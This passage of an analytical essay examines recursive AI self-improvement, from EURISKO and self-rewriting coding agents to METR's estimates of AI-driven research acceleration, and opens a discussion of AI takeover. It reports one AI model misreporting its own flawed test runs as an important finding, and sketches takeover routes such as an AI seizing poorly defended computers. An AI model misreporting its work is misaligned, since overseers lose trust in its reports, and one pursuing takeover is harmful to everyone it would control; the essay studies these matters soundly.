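In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) measured how much harder research has become. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so the figure includes equipment as well as people.

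"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress in computer chips by the steady doubling of transistor counts about every two years. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. This supports Yudkowsky's suggestion that Intel had to spend more on each doubling. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. It also fell in crop research and medicine.

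Some growth theorists reply that research has spread across more products, leaving fewer researchers for each. That could explain the figure for the whole economy, but not the one for chips, where Bloom and colleagues followed a single line of improvement. The economy-wide figure has a more serious weakness in how it measures technology. Economists count the growth in output that remains after accounting for workers and machines, so the measure also includes the effects of regulation, business conditions and errors in the data.

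The result also depends on treating each percentage gain as equally large. Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that new ideas add a roughly constant amount to productivity instead of multiplying it. If so, a falling growth rate is normal, and researchers' productivity has fallen by less than percentage gains imply. The choice of measure matters even more for chips, because a chip had about 2,300 transistors in 1971 and a doubling now adds billions. Measured in transistors added, each researcher achieves far more than before.

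Laboratories may also have had to hire less able people as they expanded, which would lower output per researcher even if ideas had not become harder to find. Copies of one capable AI would be equally able, however many there were, but they might all try the same ideas.

### When researchers multiply faster than difficulty

A fall in productivity per researcher doesn't rule out an explosion, because the number of researchers can grow faster than productivity falls. Between 1971 and 2014, for example, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling needed only about 14% more research than the last. If every doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, as in Yudkowsky's story of researchers running on their own chips, each would have taken 57% as long as the one before. An infinite series of doublings, starting with one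 that took two years, would then have taken less than five years in total.

Economists now describe AI software using r, which equals 1/β, so r for chips is about 5. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 3 for the whole economy, so r is about a third. Each doubling of technology then needs eight times as much research as the one before. If a doubling of technology only doubled the number of researchers, the next doubling would take four times as long. Research productivity is falling in both the chip industry and the economy, but under this assumption the chip industry's feedback loop would speed up and the economy's would slow down.

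Even with the lower figure, growth can accelerate if output also pays for more workers and machines, as Roodman argues in general terms. Suppose people, machines and cumulative research all double. With β at 3, technology improves by 26%, so output rises about 2.5-fold, enough to more than double all three again. For most of history, extra output did support more people, as Kremer assumed, until richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore this feedback, because a company can spend extra revenue on chips that run more AI researchers.

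American research effort has grown by about 4% a year since the 1930s. With β at 3, that supports long-run technological growth of about 1.3% a year. If AI increased effective research effort tenfold every year and experiments kept pace, technology would eventually double about once a year at the same β, for as long as the increase lasted.

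## What earlier self-improving tools show

A single feedback loop is hard to isolate in economic history because population, trade and technology grew together. A program that improves itself is easier to study because researchers can run it repeatedly and measure whether each gain is larger or smaller than the last.

### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates code that people write into instructions a computer can run, and an optimising compiler also makes the translated program faster. Because a compiler is a program, a programmer can run it on its own code, then use the faster compiler that results to compile the same code again.

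In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky explained why running an optimising compiler on its own code normally achieves nothing after one round. The compiler can change how fast a program runs but not what it does. The faster version therefore makes the same changes as the slower one, and a second round produces an identical program.

The exception is a compiler with so many possible changes to try that it runs out of time. Suppose the first round makes it 20% faster, so that it gets 20% more done in the next round. Yudkowsky assumed, unrealistically by his own account, that 20% more work finds 20% more speed. The second round then adds a fifth of the original gain, or 4 points, which makes the compiler 24% faster than at the start. The third adds 0.8 points, for a total of 24.8%. Each gain sets off another a fifth as large, so the multiplication factor k is 0.2. The total approaches

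20% / (1 − 0.2) = 25%

If k were 0.9, the same start would eventually lead to a gain of 200%. A large gain in the first round is therefore little help in predicting how much a program will eventually improve.

### EURISKO

In the 1980s, before he started Cyc, Douglas Lenat built a program that could change much more of itself. EURISKO used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for promising ideas. Some of them suggested new heuristics and could be applied to any rule in the program, including themselves. For example, EURISKO went from the rule "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". Lenat said that most of the conceptual work had gone into finding a way to write the rules so that the program's changes usually didn't break them.

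Lenat applied EURISKO to the design of computer chips and of fleets for Traveller, a war game set in space. It became Traveller champion without having played a human before. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. But its improvements led to too few others, and eventually Lenat could not get it to improve any more.

Lenat had also helped the program by removing some of its heuristics himself, so the victories were partly his. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, said that nobody seemed to have reproduced his results. It raised the possibility that EURISKO was another Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from the people around him. Without a version that runs unaided, nobody can tell how much of the success came from self-improvement.

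Yudkowsky thought EURISKO stopped improving because it lacked insight. It changed itself either blindly or by simple rules, so it had little guidance on where to look for better heuristics. Lenat decided that the program contained too little knowledge, so he turned to collecting common-sense facts in Cyc. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible, and argued that anyone who admired EURISKO as much as Yudkowsky did should take its creator's view seriously.

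Language models now supply some of what both men thought was missing. They are trained on a vast amount of text, and the program changes they generate are far better than random ones. Self-improving tools built on them therefore test both explanations. If ignorance or blind search was the only obstacle, these tools should keep improving for much longer than EURISKO did.

### Engelbart and UberTool

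Hanson's doubts about self-improving AI came partly from the history of ordinary tools. People use tools to make better tools, in loops like those he described in transport and trade. In November 2008 he imagined a company called UberTool that had found a set of tools with unusually short, strong loops. It might sell a few minor patents but would keep its main improvements private and use them to make its own developers more productive. Once its costs were low enough, it would enter most industries and dominate them. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

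He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closer to it than anyone else he knew. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to help people think, and so to help them build better computer tools. His team showed its work to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco in 1968, including hypertext, email, video conferencing and the first mouse the public had seen. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but it had a long head start with one of the most powerful inventions of the century. Even so, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

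Hanson's explanation was that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. Engelbart already had most of the big ideas, so Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped him much.

Yudkowsky thought the tools had barely helped with the hard part of the work. A word processor makes it easier to move a paragraph, but the writer's brain still has to produce the sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of writing effort spent on operating the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would really be 2%. Yudkowsky contrasted this with an imaginary mouse that would raise its user's IQ by one point with every click and so improve the process that invents tools.

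Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky believed that modern computers made people only 10% more productive than in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that most gains in office work don't speed up the invention of tools. He also doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse. He was probably right, but the mouse is a poor example of what computers contribute. Engineers also use software to design chips, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that some of these uses come close to a repeating cycle.

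He gave another reason why Engelbart could not have pulled ahead by keeping his tools secret. A company that creates 1% of the progress it uses would advance only 0.5% faster if it became 50% better at producing that 1%. Engelbart's team would still have had to buy chips and electricity from firms it could not improve. The mouse eventually spread everywhere, but the rest of the economy shared its benefits.

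Both explanations attribute most progress to people outside the team. They lead to different conclusions about AI because Yudkowsky thought that a mind, unlike a computer mouse, could take over more and more of those people's work. Hanson asked why anyone should expect that. Engelbart's failure can't settle the question, because his tools never did the outsiders' work, but it does show that a big lead in tools that help make tools need not grow.

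### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has helped improve the training of the language models it runs on. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains how it works. A programmer provides instructions, some starting code and an evaluator, a program that scores the results. Language models suggest changes to the code, the evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes.

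Google DeepMind (2025) reported using the resulting algorithms in its data centres, hardware and software. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a better method of assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also found a way to make one of the main calculations in training Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster on average. This cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%, which implies that the calculation took up about 5% of that time. Even making it instantaneous would have shortened training by only about 5%.

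This is a feedback loop, because Gemini helps make later Gemini models cheaper to train, but it is a very weak one. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, a 1% gain in efficiency would add less than 0.07 points to a model's capability score, far too little to make the next version of AlphaEvolve noticeably better at finding savings. Google benefits every time it trains a model this way, but the rate of improvement stays the same, as with the man in Yudkowsky's example who buys a single bond.

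Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has since found other savings, including a 20% cut in the extra data that Spanner, a Google database, writes to disk and a cut of nearly 9% in the storage that some software needs. These savings make Google's services cheaper without making its AI more capable. In the report, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also comments on the company's AI chips helping to design their successors. That resembles Yudkowsky's story of researchers who run on their own chips, but each new design still has to be made in a factory.

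People also decide what AlphaEvolve should improve. This work can be slow, and a faster search does not remove it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find the goals and constraints that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve does not normally rewrite itself. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code, but only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are almost always impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

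The system starts with a coding agent, made up of a language model and the software that gives it instructions and tools. The agent reads a record of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system then tests the modified agent on programming tasks. Any agent that can still edit code goes into an archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a later change may build on it. When choosing which agent to modify next, the system favours those with high scores and few descendants.

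After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, another coding test, it solved 30.7%, up from 14.2%. The improvements included a tool for editing particular lines instead of whole files, and a procedure for trying a task several times and choosing the best attempt. They also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that the system had not used during its search. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

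To test whether the agents had become better at improving agents, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original agent making every change. Progress was good at first but soon tapered off, so earlier gains in the full system had helped produce later ones. This is better evidence of recursion than anything from EURISKO, though the agent began with deliberately simple software. The best version only roughly matched the best openly available human-designed agent for SWE-bench, so much of the progress may have been catching up. One run took about two weeks, and the language model never changed.

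This kind of loop also needs a capable model. *Dalek* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment with STOP, a program that improves other programs and then works on its own code. Its average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky's idea of a threshold below which self-improvement fails, although crossing it did not cause an intelligence explosion.

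### Improving the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is good at coding tasks will also be good at redesigning agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that one successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, is instead guided by an estimate of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants will be. The Darwin Gödel Machine also has a fixed procedure for deciding what to change, and no agent can edit that procedure.

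In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable. Each agent has one part that does tasks and another that rewrites both parts. On Polyglot, the score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about the same gain as before. In a more revealing test, the researchers took agents that had developed while reviewing research papers and designing rewards for training robots, and gave them the unfamiliar job of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The researchers kept the rewriting part fixed to measure its skill.

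After 50 rounds, the original rewriting part had a typical final accuracy of zero, while the evolved one reached 63%. It had learned general methods, such as recording which changes had worked and keeping notes for later rounds. But the comparison exaggerates its advantage, because the original agent scored zero for not giving answers in the required format, and some of the gain came from fixing the format.

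After 200 rounds in which they could rewrite every part of themselves, agents with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference small enough to be chance. The experienced agents had started with a lead, but it almost disappeared. Zhang and colleagues write that they have not yet established self-accelerating improvement. Their agents could not change how the system tested them or, in the main experiments, how it chose which agent to modify.

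Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *MetaRSI / RSI2*. Their system can create training data, edit the software around a model and adjust the model itself. After each round, it revises its policy for choosing among these changes. They ran it on a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and averaged the scores from four tests of programming, science and mathematics.

The first round added 10.9 points. Starting from the resulting model, a second round with the original policy added 4.9 points, while one with the revised policy and the same budget added 7.2, so experience had made the system almost 50% more effective.

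The gains still shrank. In the fifth round, the system added 1.4 points with a revised policy and 0.7 without. On average, each round's gain was about 60% of the previous one with the revisions and about 50% without them. These ratios show that further improvements became harder to find faster than the system became better at finding them, but they are not values of k, because every round also had a new budget that would have produced some improvement anyway. The model's average score was still only about 66%, so it had not run out of questions to get right.

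Tan and colleagues also tested six leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on computer tasks from Terminal-Bench. Each model could improve the software around it but not itself. The last column of the table shows how much of the remaining failure each round removed.

| Round | Average score before | Points gained | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 7.3 | 37% |
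| 2 | 87.3 | 2.8 | 22% |
| 3 | 90.1 | 1.2 | 12% |

No score can exceed 100, so point gains had to shrink eventually. But the share of failures fixed fell too, perhaps because the remaining tasks were the hardest.

Some of these gains might have come from extra computing power rather than better design. *Dalek* cites a comparison in which systems that evolved their own software did not consistently beat a model that spent the same budget on more computation for each task. The evolved software also transferred poorly to new tasks.

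### Why the gains shrink

One explanation is that these systems can make only a limited set of changes. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that returns must diminish if this set stays fixed and quality has an upper limit. Better software can help a language model use the ability it already has, but unlimited improvement would require changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its architecture. It would also require new tests as the model outgrew the old ones.

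The Qwen experiment did change the weights, but only by adding small adjustments to the same base model. The model learned only from its own work and from automatic checks of whether its answers were right. Tan and colleagues call such a system a "closed amplifier". It can make existing skills more reliable, but new knowledge has to come from outside. This is close to Lenat's explanation of EURISKO, although a language model contains far more knowledge than EURISKO did.

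These experiments are a weak test of what would happen if an AI could redesign its whole mind. They started with models that people had trained and improved only a small part of each for a few rounds, on budgets that were tiny compared with the cost of a new leading model. Yudkowsky can reasonably say that his feedback loop requires more than this. But the results count against his expectation that progress would either flatline or race ahead. For at least several rounds, the best of these systems became better at improving themselves, even though each round brought a smaller gain than the last.

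A system would have to train a better language model and then use it to design the next one for the loop to include the model itself. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic did not think anyone had yet achieved full recursive self-improvement but warned that it could arrive before most institutions were ready. People and AI agents currently share the work of building each new model.

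## How strongly AI now speeds up AI research

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish figures on how people and AI agents divide the work of building new models. These figures measure four different things: which tasks agents can do, how much time they save, how much they raise research output, and how much faster they make capability improve. Suppose an agent can write the code for an experiment, which would take a researcher a day. If the researcher needs only an hour to explain the job and check the result, the agent saves most of a day. The researcher may use that time to run another experiment, which raises research output. But capability improves faster only if the extra experiments lead to better models sooner. Yudkowsky's feedback loop depends on this speedup in capability, which is also the hardest of the four to measure.

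### The tasks AI can do

METR, a nonprofit, gives AI models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. A horizon of five hours refers to the person's working time, and the model itself may take more or less time.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a much slower long-run trend, with horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

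The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. METR's task set in January 2026 had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. If all the times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for such errors and for people who had failed, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours would become 12 or 62.

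The trend has been hard to forecast even for people who work on it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative. METR's figure for November was close to her January prediction, although the harder tasks make the comparison inexact.

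METR's horizons cover tasks whose results a program can check. Newsroom America's summary of the November work, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), describes two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving at work that is hard to score, but from a lower level. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called it a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable results but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

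Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Staff marked the results against the requirements they would set for a colleague, and a score of 100% meant that AI could take over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models averaged 65%. They count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the blanks as an important finding about those models.

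*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise a month later with newer models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That may be the most serious fault for self-improvement, because a system that can't recognise better work will find it harder to produce.

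Epoch's tests become harder because Epoch removes the easy tasks. It dropped a basic chart-making task after an earlier Claude model usually got it right on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. The average score on the remaining tasks can stay low even as AI does more of Epoch's work.

In September and November 2026, OpenAI published two reports, both titled *Research acceleration*, on what happens when its own researchers hand work to agents. The November report estimated that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code to serve models. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

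Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and this affects the success rate. They may keep tasks they expect an agent to fail, so 46% is not the rate for all research tasks of that length. As agents improve, researchers also give them harder work, so the rate can understate how much the agents have improved.

### The time AI saves

If AI removes a fraction p of the time that research takes, and the rest takes as long as before, research goes faster by a factor of at most

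1 / (1 − p)

Removing 46% of the time research takes would make it up to 1.85 times as fast, and removing 90% would make it up to 10 times as fast. These figures follow from Amdahl's law, assuming the automated part takes no time.

OpenAI's 46% does not belong in this formula because it is a share of tasks, and the formula needs a share of time. Suppose a project consists of 80 tasks that take an hour each and 20 that take 16 hours each. An AI that does all the short ones does 80% of the tasks but saves only 80 of the 400 hours, so the project goes 1.25 times as fast. Putting 80% into the formula would wrongly give a project that goes five times as fast.

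Explaining tasks and checking the results also takes time. An agent that succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks might need 20 minutes of instructions and checking per task. If the researcher does the whole job by hand whenever the agent fails, a task takes 117 minutes on average instead of 180, which is about 1.5 times as fast. If instructions and checking take an hour, the speedup falls to 1.15 times, and if they take more than 83 minutes, the agent makes the researcher slower. Real savings could be larger, because a failed attempt may leave some useful code and the researcher can do something else while the agent works.

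Researchers themselves report far bigger gains. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they voted with emoji and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. A 12-fold speedup would mean that AI had removed 92% of the time their work used to take. Some of the gain may come from work that nobody would otherwise have done. A researcher who asks an agent for ten extra charts may get ten hours' worth of charts without saving ten hours.

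### More agents and more experiments

Before June 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used less agent time than human time. By mid-August it was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. The median researcher's use of AI, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rose from just over $600 a day in August to $2,400 in October. These figures measure what goes into research, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much science.

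The number of experiments comes closer to measuring output. In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. One researcher at Anthropic told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. But OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown significantly, and more chips allow more experiments regardless of who writes the code. The count also gives a pointless experiment the same weight as a breakthrough.

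The agents' work is spread unevenly across the research process. OpenAI sorted it into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more in every phase in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what they wrote. They have been most obviously useful for fixing technical problems. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held to help colleagues with their experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

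An episode in August suggests that OpenAI had more experiments to run than its chips could handle. After early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI allowed work on it only in more secure research environments. In the following week, the share of chips devoted to reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for good results) on models of Astra's class fell by 59%. Researchers quickly shifted chips to work on other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. If experiments are already waiting for chips, agents that prepare them faster will partly just lengthen the queue. That would fit a low value of σ, though one week at one company is weak evidence.

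### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the pace of capability gains comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For eleven weeks, Anthropic gave METR access to test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. METR compared models using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Brinsa reports that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

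The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how difficult it assumed the test tasks were, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the difference might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

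Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. ("RSI" is short for recursive self-improvement.) Adding the latest unreleased internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change in pace look more likely than a single jump.

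Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. If so, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplied that speed by about 1.7. This shortens the whole process of improving a model by 40%, far less than the 92% implied by the staff polls. Much of the difference probably comes from work that agents can't speed up. A researcher may now set up an experiment in an afternoon but still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may yield nothing worth keeping.

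Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic meant the redactions to stop other developers from learning how to go faster. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

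Anthropic's own estimates also read differently depending on the wording. In a report published in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached twofold. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and Anthropic accepted that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a figure of 1.97.

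### Recursion, or money and chips?

Faster progress might come from AI labour, or from a richer company hiring more researchers and buying more chips. METR confidently ruled out one version of the second explanation, that Anthropic had started increasing its computing power for training more quickly. But it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it was due to AI.

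Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives another reason to doubt that larger training runs are the cause. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training computation have usually been too high. If outsiders have credited computing power with gains that came from better algorithms, some of their estimates of r may be too low.

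People also discover better algorithms, though, and they need chips to test their ideas. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company could therefore spend more on experiments, find better algorithms and improve its models quickly without much larger training runs or much help from AI.

Some of the recent gains came from a change in training methods. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. They apply reinforcement learning afterwards, which does not affect that loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists his figures for four OpenAI models.

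| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The models o1 and GPT-4o predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, yet scores below o1 and o3. Kaplan uses such cases to show that text-prediction loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds.

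A new training method can speed up progress for a few years without any recursion. A company that spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning can multiply that spending many times by moving money from elsewhere, but eventually it needs a larger budget. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January update, predicted that the growth of time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027. It estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. In November, growth was still about tenfold a year.

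Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. It found no acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, but had little early data for it. This pattern suggests that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, and would also fit the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues expect.

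Even if AI caused the whole speed-up, progress might not keep accelerating. The rate at which a capability score rises could double once and then stay constant, whereas in a strong feedback loop each better model would raise the rate again.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the loop can sustain itself if each extra point of capability increases research effort by about 15%. At that rate, four points would be enough to make research 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's models seem to have gained many more points than that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released about eight months earlier, and METR's estimate implies roughly two years of such progress in the past year. Even if the gain was only 20 points, each point made research less than 3% faster, so the loop was at least five times too weak to sustain itself. This rough result is close to Naam's estimate,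 but it assumes that progress speeds up in proportion to research effort. It also averages over a year in which AI's contribution was probably growing, so the loop may have been stronger by October than the average suggests.

Different data would help to separate the causes.

| What to observe | If AI labour is the main cause | If money and chips are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| A company whose chip supply stops growing | Progress stays fast | Progress slows |
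| Teams that lose their best agents for a few weeks | Their work slows sharply | Their work slows only a little |
| Useful improvements found per unit of computing power used in experiments | Rises as agents improve | Stays flat or falls |

Companies could publish the data for the last row without running a special experiment. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how the company allocates its computing power. The first and third measures would be most useful if Anthropic also reported when its staff began using each model, because staff can use a model to develop its successor for months before its release, or without ever releasing it.

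### How people close to the work read the evidence

Cotra used METR's assessment to conclude that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". METR was more cautious in a separate document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

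Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, went further, arguing that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away and that nobody had observed a bottleneck that would prevent it. He acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so the public can't judge how strong the second claim is. He also noted that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These surprises are a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress, but they don't show how long the acceleration will last.

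The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended tasks. Epoch's results support his view, as the remaining difficulties included choosing an idea and recognising good work. Such tasks may take up a small part of a researcher's day now, but they would take up most of it if agents did everything else.

In its September report, OpenAI described agents as "meaningfully accelerating" research and set March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. But it too expected overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and computing power may become a tighter limit. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects faster change. He extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that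 Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

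## Whether faster improvement would lead to takeover

If Todd is right and AI does almost all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027, and each improvement makes the next come sooner, Anthropic would have extremely capable AI. But a takeover would also require a lead that rivals could not close in time, a way to turn ability into control over people and factories, and a reason to seize control instead of trading. The AI might attempt a takeover alone, or the company or a government might use the AI to carry one out.

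### Why innovations leak

Hanson expected leads to be small because innovations spread to others. In the posts collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he observed that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form, and that humans left chimpanzees far behind, while the first farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads. He attributed the difference mainly to how easily others could copy each innovation. Useful genes almost never pass from one species to another, so improvements to the human brain could spread only as humans spread, whereas a farmer's neighbours could watch and do the same.

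He also said that leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again, and shrink when competitors use the same standards, need each other's products or own shares in each other. Yudkowsky agreed with all of this and added that a competitor would gain a larger lead if its output quickly became an input to its own work. Many people can use the same design at once, but an AI that seized poorly defended computers could keep everyone else from using them.

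Hanson applied this reasoning to brain emulations. He couldn't see how the first successful project would be much more than a year ahead of its rivals, because news of its success would bring them enormous investment. Its owners might make trillions of dollars, and the leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but it would still have competitors.

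Yudkowsky replied that human brains could not use the most important improvements, which would be changes to how an AI thinks. He compared humans among self-improving AIs to a country that can't receive investment or adopt new technology. Hanson asked why one AI's discoveries wouldn't soon spread to other AIs. Yudkowsky thought the AIs would be too different to share much, a prediction that has done badly so far. His point about human brains is much harder to dispute, but it implies that AIs as a group could leave people behind, not that one AI would outpace the others.

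### How far ahead the leaders are

Comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones is one way to measure how quickly others catch up with the leading companies. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag as the time since a closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that.

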